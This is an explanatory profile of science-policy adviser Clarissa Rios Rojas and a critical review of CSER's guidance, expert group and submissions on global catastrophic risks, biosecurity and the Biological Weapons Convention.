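# Clarissa Rios Rojas on connecting research and policy on global catastrophic and emerging-technology risks

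## Who Clarissa Rios Rojas is and the problem she works on

Clarissa Rios Rojas is a Peruvian molecular biologist who works to get scientific knowledge to policymakers dealing with global dangers. She is a political affairs officer at the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) in Geneva. Her unit, the Implementation Support Unit, is the small secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. She came to the UN from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge research centre that studies events that could wipe out humanity or cause civilisation to collapse.

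Connecting research and policy matters in both biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) because both fields move fast, much of what they produce is dual use (the same knowledge can serve peaceful and harmful ends), and some governments have nobody who can follow the science continuously. In *The Biological Weapons Convention*, the slides for a November 2024 talk, Rios Rojas (2024) warned that without scientific input the rules could fall behind the technology and leave loopholes for malicious actors. The two fields also overlap, since software that helps a chemist design a useful protein might help someone else design a toxin. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) counts AI-enabled risks among the biological threats that any strengthening of the treaty must now cover.

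### From the laboratory to disarmament

According to *Dr Clarissa Rios Rojas*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), Rios Rojas was born in Peru in 1984 and took a first degree in biology in Lima and a master's in biomedicine at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. In June 2017 she finished a doctorate in molecular biology at the University of Queensland, where she published on the development of the mouse testis. In *Clarissa Rios Rojas* (2020), an interview for the Policy Center for the New South, she called a leadership programme in Marrakesh in 2016 her "first step out of science". She also said that her alarm at the birth of the first gene-edited babies, in China in 2018, led her to look for a place that would combine science with policy advice.

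Her first policy job was at OEFA, the agency that enforces Peru's environmental rules. In 2017 she worked there on involving citizens, particularly women, in environmental monitoring, according to the World Science Forum's *Dr Clarissa Jazmin Rios Rojas*. Her next post, at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, was closer to her training. In 500 Women Scientists' *Fitting into the Bigger Picture*, she described a project there on the social and ethical side of human genomics, due to start that May. She went on to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, having already begun to learn about weapons. OWSD's *Member Profile*, from an organisation for women scientists in developing countries, lists a 2018 course in Geneva on weapons law. That year she also attended a BWC workshop organised by the Implementation Support Unit, her present employer.

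She moved to CSER in March 2020, as the first wave of COVID-19 spread, to be what she called in the 2020 interview "the bridge between research and policy makers". Until February 2023, the Templeton Foundation funded the project she worked on. She was still at CSER when the report *Building a Science-Policy Interface* (Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues, 2023) came out on 20 February 2023. She joined the UN later that year or in early 2024, and on 25 April 2024 she gave a talk, *The role of scientific advice in multilateral disarmament* (2024), as an officer of the Implementation Support Unit.

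### The terms she uses

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would do severe harm worldwide. Rios Rojas usually counts harm as severe if it kills more than 10% of the human population, which today would be more than 800 million people. The abstract of her 2022 talk gives nuclear winter and super-volcanic eruptions as examples. The talk has almost the same title as *Building a science-policy interface*, a report by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR).

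*The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an essay collection that Rios Rojas co-edited, does not define a global catastrophe only by the number of deaths. It also includes disasters that governments and companies together cannot control, and the failure of a system on which the world depends. Under this wider definition, a collapse of the food trade could qualify before anyone had counted the victims. A death threshold is easier to explain to a minister, but it is hard to apply in advance because nobody knows how many people an event would kill.

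In the 2023 report, Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues use a formula from disaster research:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the eruption or the virus, exposure is who and what stands in its way, and vulnerability is how badly they cope. The report's examples of vulnerability are social: extreme poverty, disinformation and distrust of government. The report gives no figures for the formula, so it is more a way of thinking about risk than a calculation. But because the three terms are multiplied, lowering any one of them lowers the overall risk, so people who run health services or grain reserves can help prevent catastrophe even where they can do nothing about the hazard.

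An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone is the clearest example. The second half of the definition is less clear, because it is usually worded as the destruction of humanity's potential for a desirable future, and people disagree about which futures are desirable. Beard and colleagues therefore suggest treating extinction risk as a separate category.

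Foresight covers structured methods for identifying possible developments and preparing for them, rather than predicting the future. In horizon scanning, the method closest to Rios Rojas's own field, a panel of experts collects early signs of change and picks out those that deserve attention soon. She co-authored such a scan of bioengineering in 2020 with several dozen others. Governments can also assign foresight to a permanent office, as Singapore has done with its Centre for Strategic Futures.

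A science-policy interface is a standing arrangement through which researchers and officials exchange knowledge and work on policy together, so a single briefing would not count. CSER's *A Science Policy Interface for GCR* (global catastrophic risk) emphasizes building knowledge, sharing information and bringing the two communities' aims closer. Its example is the expert group that Rios Rojas set up from Cambridge in 2021.

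Science diplomacy is the loosest of these terms. In 2010 the Royal Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science divided it into three activities, and most writers have kept the division. Science in diplomacy means scientists advising diplomats. The organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban has a scientific board for this, and a temporary group under that board spent two years answering seven questions about toxins from the organisation's head. Diplomacy for science means governments negotiating so that research can happen, for instance by agreeing to share the cost of a particle accelerator. Science for diplomacy means using joint research to improve relations between countries that otherwise get on badly. Rios Rojas calls herself a science diplomat in her CSER profile, and nearly everything she has published under that description concerns advice to policymakers.

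### The treaty

The BWC bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. These weapons use microorganisms, such as viruses and bacteria, or poisons that living things make to cause disease or death in people, animals or plants. States adopted the treaty in 1972, and it entered into force in 1975. It was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. In November 2024, Rios Rojas put its membership at 187 states.

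The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification regime, with no inspectorate to visit laboratories and no routine procedure for checking that members comply. By contrast, the treaty banning nuclear tests has a worldwide network of monitoring stations that send their readings to an international data centre. Biological work is also harder to check than a nuclear explosion, because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, so its presence in a building proves little.

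In a video message on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told member states that the biological weapons treaty lacks verification, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He added that the treaty has no permanent body to assess developments in science and technology. Rios Rojas's job and her long-standing subject both concern this second gap.

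### Why research fails to reach officials

Rios Rojas, Payne and their colleagues think the problem is that researchers and officials work towards different ends. Researchers want to know something, argue from logic and finish a project with a publication, while officials have to act, look for consensus and finish a policy process with a decision. Neither side is at fault in this account, but work that satisfies one can be useless to the other.

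Even good research can reach policymakers at the wrong time. The members of the BWC meet each December, and *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a 2021 guide for academics by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, gives the example of a bioweapons expert who plans to offer advice around July. An excellent paper published in January may have to wait most of a year. Poor timing can do more harm during negotiations. Rios Rojas said in a November 2024 talk that the lack of real-time scientific advice had delayed agreement on matters such as the regulation of dual-use technologies, though her slides name no particular negotiation and the claim is hard to check.

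Research can also arrive on time but be unusable because it is full of jargon. Numbers can cause problems too, since an official may mistake an expert's rough estimate for the result of a quantitative analysis and feel misled on finding out. Other research never reaches the people who might use it because they are not looking for it. Global catastrophic risks have no regular place on political agendas, so ministries do not commission work on them, and governments see planning for them as desirable but not essential. Politicians answer to short electoral cycles and tend to take a risk seriously only after it has struck, whatever experts said beforehand.

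Researchers, in turn, often do not know what officials need. The 2021 guide advises them to ask before the research begins, but academic careers give them little reason to do so. Applications for jobs and fellowships generally have a section for peer-reviewed publications but none for policy work.

Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues also describe their field as it stood during the pandemic. Governance was split by hazard, with one treaty for nuclear weapons and another for biological ones. Most academic research on catastrophic risk came from the United States and Britain. Academics and people in policy did not trust each other much. The concentration of research in rich countries troubled Rios Rojas in particular. Rios Rojas (2021) told a UN meeting in May 2021 that global injustice and inequality were drivers of extreme risk.

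This diagnosis is based on experience. CSER consulted people in universities, non-governmental organisations and governments in early 2021, and the expert group that followed had 31 members, more of them from policy organisations than from universities. But the policy members came from UN offices, regional bodies and think tanks, and the membership list includes nobody in a post at a national ministry. The group that wrote the diagnosis therefore included few of the people whose habits it describes.

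A harder problem, which the group partly concedes in its report, is that research on global catastrophic risk is young, and its advocates cannot claim firm conclusions or well-tested recommendations. They ask for attention because the stakes are high. An official might reasonably reply that high stakes do not make weak evidence strong, and that the trouble lies in the research rather than in how it is communicated. Better communication would not answer that objection or lengthen electoral cycles. In its summary of the report, CSER calls an interface "one tool among many" and says it would be naive to expect one to solve such problems alone.

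### How much she has written about AI

AI comes up often in this work but is almost never its subject, and it usually appears as one catastrophic risk in a list. The abstract of the 2022 talk mentions "misaligned AI", meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, alongside volcanoes and climate change. The 2023 report briefly mentions the misuse and unintended consequences of badly regulated AI, alongside bioweapons and nuclear war. One session of the group's October 2022 workshop was about auditing AI systems. Rios Rojas's UN statement of May 2021 is about emerging technologies in general and does not name AI.

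The 2021 guide has more on AI. AI is first on its list of topics on which policymakers want advice, and the first of its six case studies follows a submission on AI to the House of Lords. The steps explain how to answer a call for evidence by sharing out the drafting, keeping the submission short and agreeing who will reply to follow-up questions. They don't cover what the submission argued about AI. Two of the ten chapters in *The Era of Global Risk* are about AI, one on the history of AI safety research and the other on AI's military uses. Rios Rojas didn't write either chapter.

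Since moving to the UN, Rios Rojas has presented AI as a tool that changes biology. A single bullet point in her November 2024 slides gives its rapid development as a reason the BWC matters now, and lists biological design tools, large language models and cloud laboratories, where customers can order experiments over the internet. She doesn't develop the argument there.

Her biographies discuss AI more than her writings do. The Policy Center for the New South's profile, *Clarissa Rios Rojas*, names AI-enabled biology as a focus of her present job, and in her CSER profile she said she was eager to work for an organisation concerned with AI strategy, policy and ethics. None of the texts described here gives her own view on how likely an AI catastrophe is, or on how governments should regulate the companies that build AI. Most of them also have several authors, and the slides are a UN official's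 explanation of a treaty to its members. It would be a mistake to attribute Guterres's warnings about AI and biological weapons to her because she works in the same organisation.

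## How researchers can engage with policymakers: the 2021 guide

Rios Rojas and colleagues wrote their 2021 guide, *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, for researchers at CSER and similar institutes. Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues (2024) shortened it to ten pages for a book, under the title *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk*, with Paul Ingram of CSER as a fourth author.

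The advice comes almost entirely from inside the centre. Nine CSER experts answered a survey, six gave interviews of an hour or more, and 26 took part in a two-hour focus group. From the policy side, a policymaker affiliated with CSER and a science-policy broker (someone who puts researchers in touch with officials) each gave a half-hour interview. The appendix prints the interview questions but none of the answers, so readers cannot tell whether all six researchers supported a given tip or only one did.

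### What counts as policy impact

Rios Rojas and colleagues define policy impact as a demonstrable contribution that research makes to society and the economy. They draw on the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which the UK uses to assess its universities' research and allocate funding. In 2014 the REF began to count effects outside academia, including those on public policy, health and quality of life. Universities describe these effects in case studies, and they submitted more than 6,000 in 2021, according to UKRI's *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 impact case studies*.

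The word "demonstrable" makes the definition difficult to apply. Cambridge's advice to its researchers lists signs of impact such as a citation in a government report, a change in public understanding or a better public service. But a citation doesn't show that a paper changed anyone's mind, and a conversation that changed a minister's mind may leave no record. Rios Rojas and colleagues accept this and still call such conversations worthwhile. They also count new skills as a sign of policy impact, which stretches the term, because a researcher can gain skills without any change in policy. Hopkins, Oliver and colleagues (2021), in *Are research-policy engagement activities informed by policy theory and evidence?*, call impact notoriously hard to conceptualise and measure.

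The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, CSER's case study for REF 2021, is an example of what universities offer as proof of impact. Six of its twelve pieces of supporting evidence are testimonials. Lord Bird, a peer campaigning for a law to protect future generations, confirmed that neither his campaign nor his draft bill would exist without CSER's work. He is well placed to know, but he is also an ally who had visited the centre to discuss the bill and co-chaired a parliamentary group that CSER researchers helped set up.

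Another claim, that CSER influenced OpenAI's approach to publishing, rests mainly on the order of events. In a 2018 report it co-wrote on the malicious use of AI, CSER urged more caution in publishing research, and in early 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results. The supporting testimonial comes from the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition, not from OpenAI. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for the delay.

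### Starting before publication

Rios Rojas and colleagues begin by correcting seven misconceptions. The most important for the rest of their advice is the belief that policy engagement starts once a paper is out. By then the researcher has fixed the question, the method and the timetable. A team that has spent three years estimating the probability of a famine cannot easily help a ministry that wants to know how much grain to store. Rios Rojas and her colleagues recommend working with officials when designing the research, while conducting it and when delivering the results. The 2024 chapter says more bluntly that treating engagement as an afterthought is a common mistake among think tanks as well as academics.

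They also reject the ideas that only a change in the law counts as impact and that governments want advice only from natural scientists. They don't think a researcher must first take a course or master the policy cycle, the sequence of stages through which a proposal becomes policy. Officials come to researchers for their subject knowledge and usually handle the procedure themselves. However, two of the guide's own cases list knowledge of parliamentary language and processes among the skills needed.

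### Six engagements by CSER

The core of the guide is six case studies of CSER's engagements rather than Rios Rojas's own. At least three began before she joined the centre.

The AI case, the submission to the House of Lords, began in 2017 with a committee's open call for evidence. The team worked in a shared online document, listing established and new evidence in bullet points and drawing a diagram of how the topics were related. When the committee asked follow-up questions, the team member who knew most about each one replied after getting the co-authors' agreement. Afterwards, the team held workshops with other institutions and wrote articles for the media.

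Beard submitted *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) in October 2017, with help from five colleagues, three of them at CSER. He arranged it around questions the committee had asked. The first section is about who gains from AI and who doesn't, the second about the chance that future advances will pose catastrophic risks, and the third about regulation, including the possibility that governments will make matters worse. The committee published *AI in the UK* (2018) six months later. Cambridge used a footnote in it as evidence of influence in its REF case study, but the footnote cites the report on malicious use, which CSER had written separately with an Oxford institute. It remains unclear what Beard's evidence changed.

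The case on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) began without a call, after the treaty's Eighth Review Conference had made little progress. The guide's first step is to find a weakness of this kind in a UN process and choose topics that bear on it. The organisers then work with someone who knows the process well and can tell them what is realistic. Next they talk to the people involved, to learn what each expects and to earn some trust, and only then hold a workshop. Each participant speaks for five minutes under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The organisers write up the discussion in versions for different readers and submit the report to the BWC for circulation.

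Rhodes, later a co-author of the guide, and Malcolm Dando of the Bradford Disarmament Research Centre led the workshop, according to CSER's *Eighth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention*. They wanted each session to produce a few next steps that participants could take before the treaty's 2017 meeting. According to CSER's *Workshop Report Series*, the discussion used three scenarios for that meeting: a better programme of work, more of the same, or nothing until the next review conference in 2021. The group soon saw that one of the two worse outcomes was likely, so it spent more of its time on what could be done over several years. The organisers produced one report for people who knew the treaty, another with background for those who didn't, and a summary.

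This is a sensible way to run a workshop, and CSER used a similar approach in April 2023, when 19 experts met in Cambridge after the Ninth Review Conference, according to CSER's *Workshop Report* (2023). The evidence that it influenced any government is much weaker. The REF case study lists contributions to the treaty's 2017 and 2018 meetings and cites the final report of a UN meeting as corroboration, but such a report can show only that CSER took part.

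The other four cases are closer to campaigning or consultancy:

- **A parliamentary group.** Cambridge students studied how political systems represent future generations, published a paper recommending a group in the UK parliament, and worked with CSER to recruit enough members to form one.
- **A bill.** Lord Bird introduced the bill on future generations, and CSER researchers helped to draft it. By the account in the 2024 chapter it passed the House of Lords but ran out of time in the Commons.
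- **Foresight for the World Health Organization.** CSER reviewed the available methods, designed a system with the organisation's staff and coached them through its first use. The two sides shared authorship of two publications, partly to secure the organisation's commitment.
- **Advice to the Cabinet Office.** CSER was invited to present recommendations to this central UK department. The team followed a script and avoided improvising.

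### The checklist, the warnings and the costs

Rios Rojas and colleagues turn this experience into a checklist of more than fifty questions, sorted by stage of research. For the stage before the work starts, they ask whether the grant application covers policy relevance and includes money for engagement. They suggest political advisers as contacts for short-term advocacy and civil servants for the long term.

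During the research, the main question is how, where and when to influence policy. In the guide's bioweapons example, advice given in July presumably leaves delegations time to consult their governments, which is much harder once the December meeting is under way. Researchers should also send brokers a summary of their work at this stage, so that the brokers can match it to a policy process before the research is finished.

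Once researchers have their results, the guide advises them to ask their contacts what format would help, rehearse answers to likely questions and try out their recommendations on former civil servants. The last step is one of the few that the guide marks as highly recommended. It also takes little effort, and someone who used to receive such recommendations can spot an unworkable one before a serving official does.

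In the final stage, evaluation, researchers should ask their government contact for the "action notes", the list of tasks that officials took away from a meeting. These notes are about the closest an outsider can get to a record of what the advice led to. Only about four of the sixteen questions at this stage concern what happened in policy. Most of the rest concern what the researcher gained, such as new skills, a wider network or the chance of an academic paper.

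Some of the warnings are easy to follow, such as those to avoid jargon and label estimates as estimates. The guide also advises researchers to concentrate on a few members of parliament at first. The 2024 chapter supports this advice by arguing that one member who devotes energy to an issue is worth far more than several who would vote for it but never make it a priority.

The guide also advises anyone asking for more money for one thing to say what could get less. Naming a cut makes the request more credible, since a minister has to find the money somewhere. But this advice is harder to follow, because an expert on pandemics may know nothing about the programme she proposes to cut, and its defenders will know more than she does.

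Rios Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that policy work takes time from research, that officials may never use the advice, and that even when policy changes, it can be hard to trace the result or claim credit. Because academic careers reward policy work so little, they ask universities to give it weight when recruiting. They also list benefits, including consultancy income and a better reputation for the institution.

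### Information, advocacy and lobbying

One page of the checklist has questions about whether researchers are communicating uncertainty and the weaknesses of their work, whether their narratives appeal to readers' emotions, and whether they are showing politicians that a recommendation won't lose them votes. A researcher can do all of this honestly, for example by describing a famine vividly and still saying that its probability is a guess. But the advice to disclose uncertainty is in tension with the advice to persuade, especially in a field where the estimates are rough and the stories are about the end of civilisation. Reassuring politicians about votes is also a problem because an expert on volcanoes, for example, has no particular knowledge of elections.

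There is still a case for appealing to emotion. In *The dos and don’ts of influencing policy*, a 2019 systematic review of 86 publications that advise academics, Oliver and Cairney point out that policymakers never have time to weigh all the evidence and rely on shortcuts such as trust, habit and emotion. The way a researcher frames a problem can therefore decide whether policymakers listen. But Oliver and Cairney have doubts about storytelling, because it raises questions about a researcher's duty to represent the data fully and because it takes charisma, which the 2021 guide lists as a useful skill but not everyone has.

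The 2024 chapter drops the questions about emotional appeals and votes. Rios Rojas and colleagues don't explain why, but the rest of the checklist is gone too, so the questions may have been cut for length. The chapter instead says that researchers build trust by stating uncertainties clearly and exposing their assumptions, which is better advice. It keeps some of the guide's pragmatism, recommending that researchers fit their message to the framing policymakers already use unless they aim to change it.

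This reflects an older dispute about the role of researchers. Oliver and Cairney distinguish an honest broker, who explains the evidence and the options and leaves the choice to others, from an issue advocate, who recommends a course of action. Some of the publications they reviewed argue that academics on public salaries have a duty to influence policy. Others reply that academics' main asset is their independence, which they lose by taking sides. The two roles are difficult to keep separate in practice, because policymakers often want a trusted person's candid opinion more than another study.

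CSER has not settled whether it should lobby, advocate or provide information. In the REF summary that the guide reproduces, the centre credits its success to its "research and lobbying activity". But Rios Rojas and colleagues recommend at the end of the guide that staff discuss how these activities differ and which of them CSER wants to do. The 2024 chapter includes the summary but not this recommendation.

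In *Leading research–policy engagement*, a study of organisations that carry evidence to policymakers, Martin (2025) offers one possible way to tell advocacy groups from evidence intermediaries. Advocacy groups gather evidence for a position they already hold, whereas intermediaries promote the use of evidence whatever it implies for a particular policy. CSER falls somewhere between the two. It is committed to reducing existential risk, but that goal doesn't require a particular view on policies such as licensing AI companies. However, its help with Lord Bird's bill was advocacy by any reasonable standard.

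Open advocacy is easier for an audience to judge. On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron began a speech in the UK House of Lords on the dangers of superintelligence by thanking the campaign group ControlAI for its support in preparing the speech (Hansard, 2026). His listeners could therefore take that support into account. An audience cannot allow for advocacy in this way when a researcher presents a preferred policy as if it followed directly from the science.

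### Whether the advice works

Oliver and Cairney found that the advice they reviewed was mostly common sense, and that most of it came from people who considered themselves successful at influencing policy. Very little of it was based on studies of what had worked. Many of the pieces cited each other, sometimes repeating the exact phrasing.

Interviewers for the 2021 guide asked CSER researchers why they thought an engagement had succeeded, and the guide lists its six cases as successful engagements. Without failed engagements for comparison, readers can't tell which steps mattered. CSER may have shared drafts and built trust just as carefully in engagements that failed.

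CSER is also unusually well connected. The guide lists about fifty bodies the centre has worked with, including the Cabinet Office, DeepMind, Lloyd's of London and the BWC's Implementation Support Unit, which now employs Rios Rojas. A researcher at a small university in Lima, without such contacts, could follow every step and still not get a reply from policymakers.

Rios Rojas and colleagues list the review as the only journal article in their reading list, and parts of their checklist seem to come from it. They ask whether a study includes "estimated probabilities of events, quantities or modelled parameters", which almost exactly matches advice that Oliver and Cairney quote from an earlier paper. If the checklist does draw on the review, the guide repeats the tips but leaves out the review's main criticism of them, that hardly anyone had tested whether they work.

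The review also found that engagement has greater downsides for some researchers than for others. Junior researchers have more to lose if it harms their careers, and women and people of colour are more exposed to abuse. The guide lists the downsides without mentioning these differences.

Later research has not filled the gap. In *What works to promote research-policy engagement?*, Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) identified 1,923 activities in 513 organisations and found that only about 6% had been evaluated. The most common activities disseminated research through things like policy briefs and conferences, which participants valued but which showed little effect on policy. Only two of the 174 activities involving formal requests for evidence, the route CSER took to the Lords committee, had been evaluated. *What works when it comes to policy engagement*, published by UPEN, a network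 of over a hundred UK universities, concedes that "we don't really know what works".

The most relevant newer study covers a programme in which Cambridge was a partner. Mäkelä, Boaz and Oliver (2025), in *The Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE) programme in England*, evaluated fellowships, small grants, training and events at five universities between 2021 and 2024. They interviewed 129 people, observed 32 activities and received 42 survey responses. Of the survey respondents, 29 reported better skills and 27 better relationships or more trust, but the evaluators found no evidence of an effect on policy.

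This suggests that the gains the guide's evaluation questions mostly cover can occur without any visible change in policy. It does not prove that engagement fails, because participants expected any effect on policy to take time and the programme's design didn't allow a clear comparison between methods. The evaluators also found that the people with the most experience benefited most, which is a reason to doubt that advice from a well-connected centre will work as well for newcomers.

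Rios Rojas and colleagues reply to this near the end of the checklist, where they ask what would have happened without the engagement, and whether it made a bigger change more likely. This is the right question, and the second half allows for cases such as Lord Bird's bill, which failed to become law but, according to the 2024 chapter, stimulated debate in parliament about the long term. The guide gives no method for answering the question. A modest one would be for researchers to write down before a meeting what they expect officials to do anyway, and compare that with the action notes afterwards.

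The guide also leaves open how CSER should divide its effort. One strategy is to give direct advice in fewer policy processes and take the time to understand how each works and which bodies are most able to bring about change. The other is to join as many as possible, learn from each and spread the chances of success. The choice depends on whether success is mostly luck, which favours joining many, or requires knowledge and trust that take years to build, which favours concentrating on a few. The BWC case supports concentration, since it relied on people who already knew the treaty, but it is only one case. CSER's own records could have helped answer the question, but in 2021 Rios Rojas and colleagues were still recommending that the centre's spreadsheet of engagements include a column for the final outcome.

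## The expert group and the submissions to governments and the UN

Working from CSER, Rios Rojas set up an expert group in 2021. Its purpose was broader than that of the engagements in the 2021 guide, which each had a single target, such as a select committee or a treaty meeting. CSER wanted researchers and people in policy to know one another before a deadline arrived, and to write recommendations that a particular country or institution could try out.

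### How the group worked

CSER began in February 2021 with a scoping exercise. Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues list 20 people who took part, six of them from CSER. The others included someone from the Finnish government and two members of the House of Lords. CSER asked them what needed to change in the governance of global catastrophic risks, what had already worked and what two workshops could realistically achieve. It then decided to recruit academics who knew how policy processes work, and "policy brokers" with an interest in future risks. That choice helps explain why the group included nobody from a national ministry.

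The group formed in July 2021. It had 31 members, one of them independent and the rest from 23 organisations. CSER speaks of colleagues from more than 30 organisations, so it must also be counting people it consulted at the start and guests at the workshops.

The first workshop was held online over two days in October 2021, jointly with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, two of whose staff were members of the expert group. The participants agreed on a mission and then ranked the problems they wanted to solve. On the research side, they wanted an agenda of questions that matter to policymakers, training in how to write for them, and guides to agreements such as the BWC. On the policy side, they wanted to map who governs which risk and what limits them, and to train officials through games and red-team exercises, in which people attack a plan to find its weaknesses.

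The group then met monthly from January to May 2022, and most meetings focused on a practical task. In March the members discussed a database of policy recommendations, and in April they advised on a plan for a scientific advisory board for the BWC. CSER hoped that subgroups would form and continue on their own. The best-attended meeting, at 2 p.m. British time, was about the UN's Summit of the Future, and the worst-attended, at 9 a.m., was about sharing good practice. Five meetings are too few to show whether the topic or the time affected attendance. Email worked best between meetings, while the LinkedIn group and shared Google Drive worked worst because only some members used them often.

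Rios Rojas described her May 2022 talk at the UN's disaster-risk conference in Bali as "a direct invitation" to join the group. CSER did not ask until July whether the existing members wanted a bigger group. The 2023 report doesn't record whether anyone joined because of the talk.

Fifteen of the 31 members came to the second workshop, in Cambridge in October 2022, along with five guests. Seven of the 20 were CSER staff or affiliates. On the first day, members brought unfinished work for the others to criticise, including a grant proposal on refuges for a global catastrophe. On the second day, they used a template to write policy recommendations. For each one, they had to define the problem, suggest up to three improvements, list the obstacles and describe a route to success that named an organisation, an event and a date.

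The most developed result was a draft proposal for a Chief Risk Officer in the office of the UN Secretary-General. The officer would devote 80% of the effort to preventing global catastrophic risks and 20% to mitigating them, and could run an alarm system to track how the risks developed. Supporters would write a one-page case for the post with links to the evidence, find a few states to champion it (Finland, South Korea, South Africa and Canada were suggested) and take it to the UN's advisory board on multilateralism.

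This proposal is more concrete than most recommendations on catastrophic risk, and anyone can check whether the UN created the post. Its weakness is that the group suggested a director's grade, and a director would have to persuade heads of UN agencies who are considerably more senior. CSER's later page on the group's achievements doesn't mention the proposal.

### What the group achieved

CSER says the group raised awareness of catastrophic risks beyond academia, built trust between academics and people working in policy, identified weak points in research and policy, and amplified views from the Global South. These achievements are CSER's own claims, while the dates, workshops and membership are matters of record.

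CSER also did the evaluation. In July 2022 it sent the members a survey, mainly to help plan the next workshop, and 20 of the 31 replied. The 11 who didn't reply may well have been the least involved. There was no earlier survey of the members' knowledge or trust to compare the answers with, and no outsider assessed the results.

The claim about trust has the weakest support. In reporting the results, Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues say they asked members whether the monthly meetings were a good way to build trust and a shared understanding. A member could agree that the meetings were a good way to build trust without trusting anyone more than before. In the questionnaire reproduced in their appendix, however, the question is only about understanding each other's work and aims.

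The claim about awareness has a different problem, which is that CSER had picked people who already worked on disarmament, disaster preparedness or global risk. They may have learned a good deal from each other, but the subject was not new to them. CSER also credits the group with leading its members to work with UN bodies, including the disaster-risk office and the Secretary-General's office, but some members already worked for those two offices.

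Rios Rojas had complained that research on catastrophic risk came mostly from the United States and Britain. Of the group's 31 members, eleven were from Europe, five from South America and one from Africa. Two of the South Americans, including Rios Rojas, worked in Britain. The October workshop still included a talk on African perspectives on disasters and a session that tested the recommendations against conditions in the Global South. One of the participants' favourite ideas was a course on risk reduction for civil servants, written by professionals from the Global South, who would then decide what officials learn rather than only being consulted. The 2023 report gives no example of a government or UN body that changed a policy after hearing these views.

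CSER's overall assessment calls an interface "one tool among many", but says that the group "very successfully" created a place where people could form relationships and rethink old assumptions. That seems plausible, since members kept attending for a year, in varying numbers, and several wrote the report together. But the claim is about the group's effect on its members, while its stated purpose was to improve global governance.

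The group has probably stopped meeting. Its funding ended in February 2023, and Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues ended their report that month by appealing for sponsors to continue the work. CSER's page on the group describes the work in the past tense, dates it from January 2021 to February 2023 and presents the approach as a model for others. Rios Rojas has since left for the UN. If the group did end with its grant, it was a two-year project rather than a standing arrangement, and the trust its members built in that time will be of little use if they lose touch.

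### Inequality and foresight at the UN

Two months before the group formed, Rios Rojas spoke at a UN forum on science and technology as a CSER researcher and a member of the Global Young Academy, an organisation of early-career scientists. She presented her four points as outcomes of CSER's research, so they are the centre's positions as well as hers.

She first asked governments to set up formal, global mechanisms to monitor the effects of emerging technologies on biodiversity, including unintended catastrophic ones. She cited in support the Dasgupta Review, a study of the economics of biodiversity, and a report by IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature. These are good sources on the consequences of biodiversity loss, but she did not address whether a monitoring system would detect a harmful technology early enough to stop it.

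Her second request was for every nation to have an office that studies future risks from technology. In September 2021 the UN Secretary-General proposed something similar for the UN itself: a Futures Lab and a report on global risks every five years. Several governments and the OECD already had foresight units, and many people were recommending them, so the timing is only suggestive of her influence.

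In the speech, Rios Rojas said that injustice and inequality increase extreme risk in two ways. They worsen particular hazards, such as climate change and global conflict, and they make whole societies more vulnerable and less able to respond. On this view, reducing poverty is part of preventing catastrophes. In a pandemic, for example, workers without savings or sick pay can't afford to stay at home, so the virus spreads faster and reaches people who are well off too.

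But on this point she asked only that governments include the social sciences when they assess technological threats. Social scientists can find out who would suffer most from a new technology, though this doesn't make anyone less poor. A reader who accepts her argument might expect a proposal about, for example, access to vaccines or which countries get a say in the rules. The speech was only a few paragraphs long, which partly excuses the omission. Her later work on the expert group dealt with who gets a say.

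Finally, she told the delegates that scientists were their allies and were ready to "co-create policies" with them, and offered the 2021 guide as evidence. She gave no cost, deadline or responsible body for any of her three requests, so it is practically impossible to tell whether the speech had any effect.

### The evidence on synthetic biology

A government consultation is easier to assess, because officials set the questions in advance and later publish what they decided. In February 2022 the UK government invited evidence for a new biosecurity strategy covering pandemics, drug-resistant infections, animal and plant diseases, deliberate attacks, laboratory accidents and dual-use research. It told respondents to keep to the questions in its call for evidence for the *Biological Security Strategy* (2022).

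In *Synthetic Biology Policy Recommendations*, Rios Rojas, Petrovan and Sutherland (2022) set out to answer two of the questions: what main opportunities and threats the UK faced then and would face in five years, and how the government should "prioritise its efforts" to identify and respond to them. Petrovan and Sutherland worked at BioRISC, a biosecurity research group at a Cambridge college.

Synthetic biology is the design of organisms or biological parts that do not exist in nature. One example in the evidence is a bacterium with an artificial genome. Another is the gene drive, a genetic change engineered so that almost all of an animal's offspring inherit it, which lets it spread through a wild population. A gene drive could stop mosquitoes from passing on malaria, or wipe out the mosquitoes.

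Rios Rojas and her two co-authors made eleven recommendations. The most specific is that funders should require every synthetic biology project to include biological containment. Researchers could give an organism a "kill switch" triggered by a chemical, make it dependent on a nutrient, or program it to self-destruct when its population becomes too dense. They could also use a kind of genetic material not found in nature, so that the organism can't exchange genes with natural ones.

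One difficulty with this is that evolution favours cells whose kill switches have broken, because they survive and multiply while the others die. The evidence includes a request for research on whether synthetic organisms can survive outside the laboratory and how fast they evolve, which partly addresses the problem. The other difficulty is that a gene drive is useful only if it spreads, so a strict containment rule would need an exception for one of the technologies whose benefits the evidence describes.

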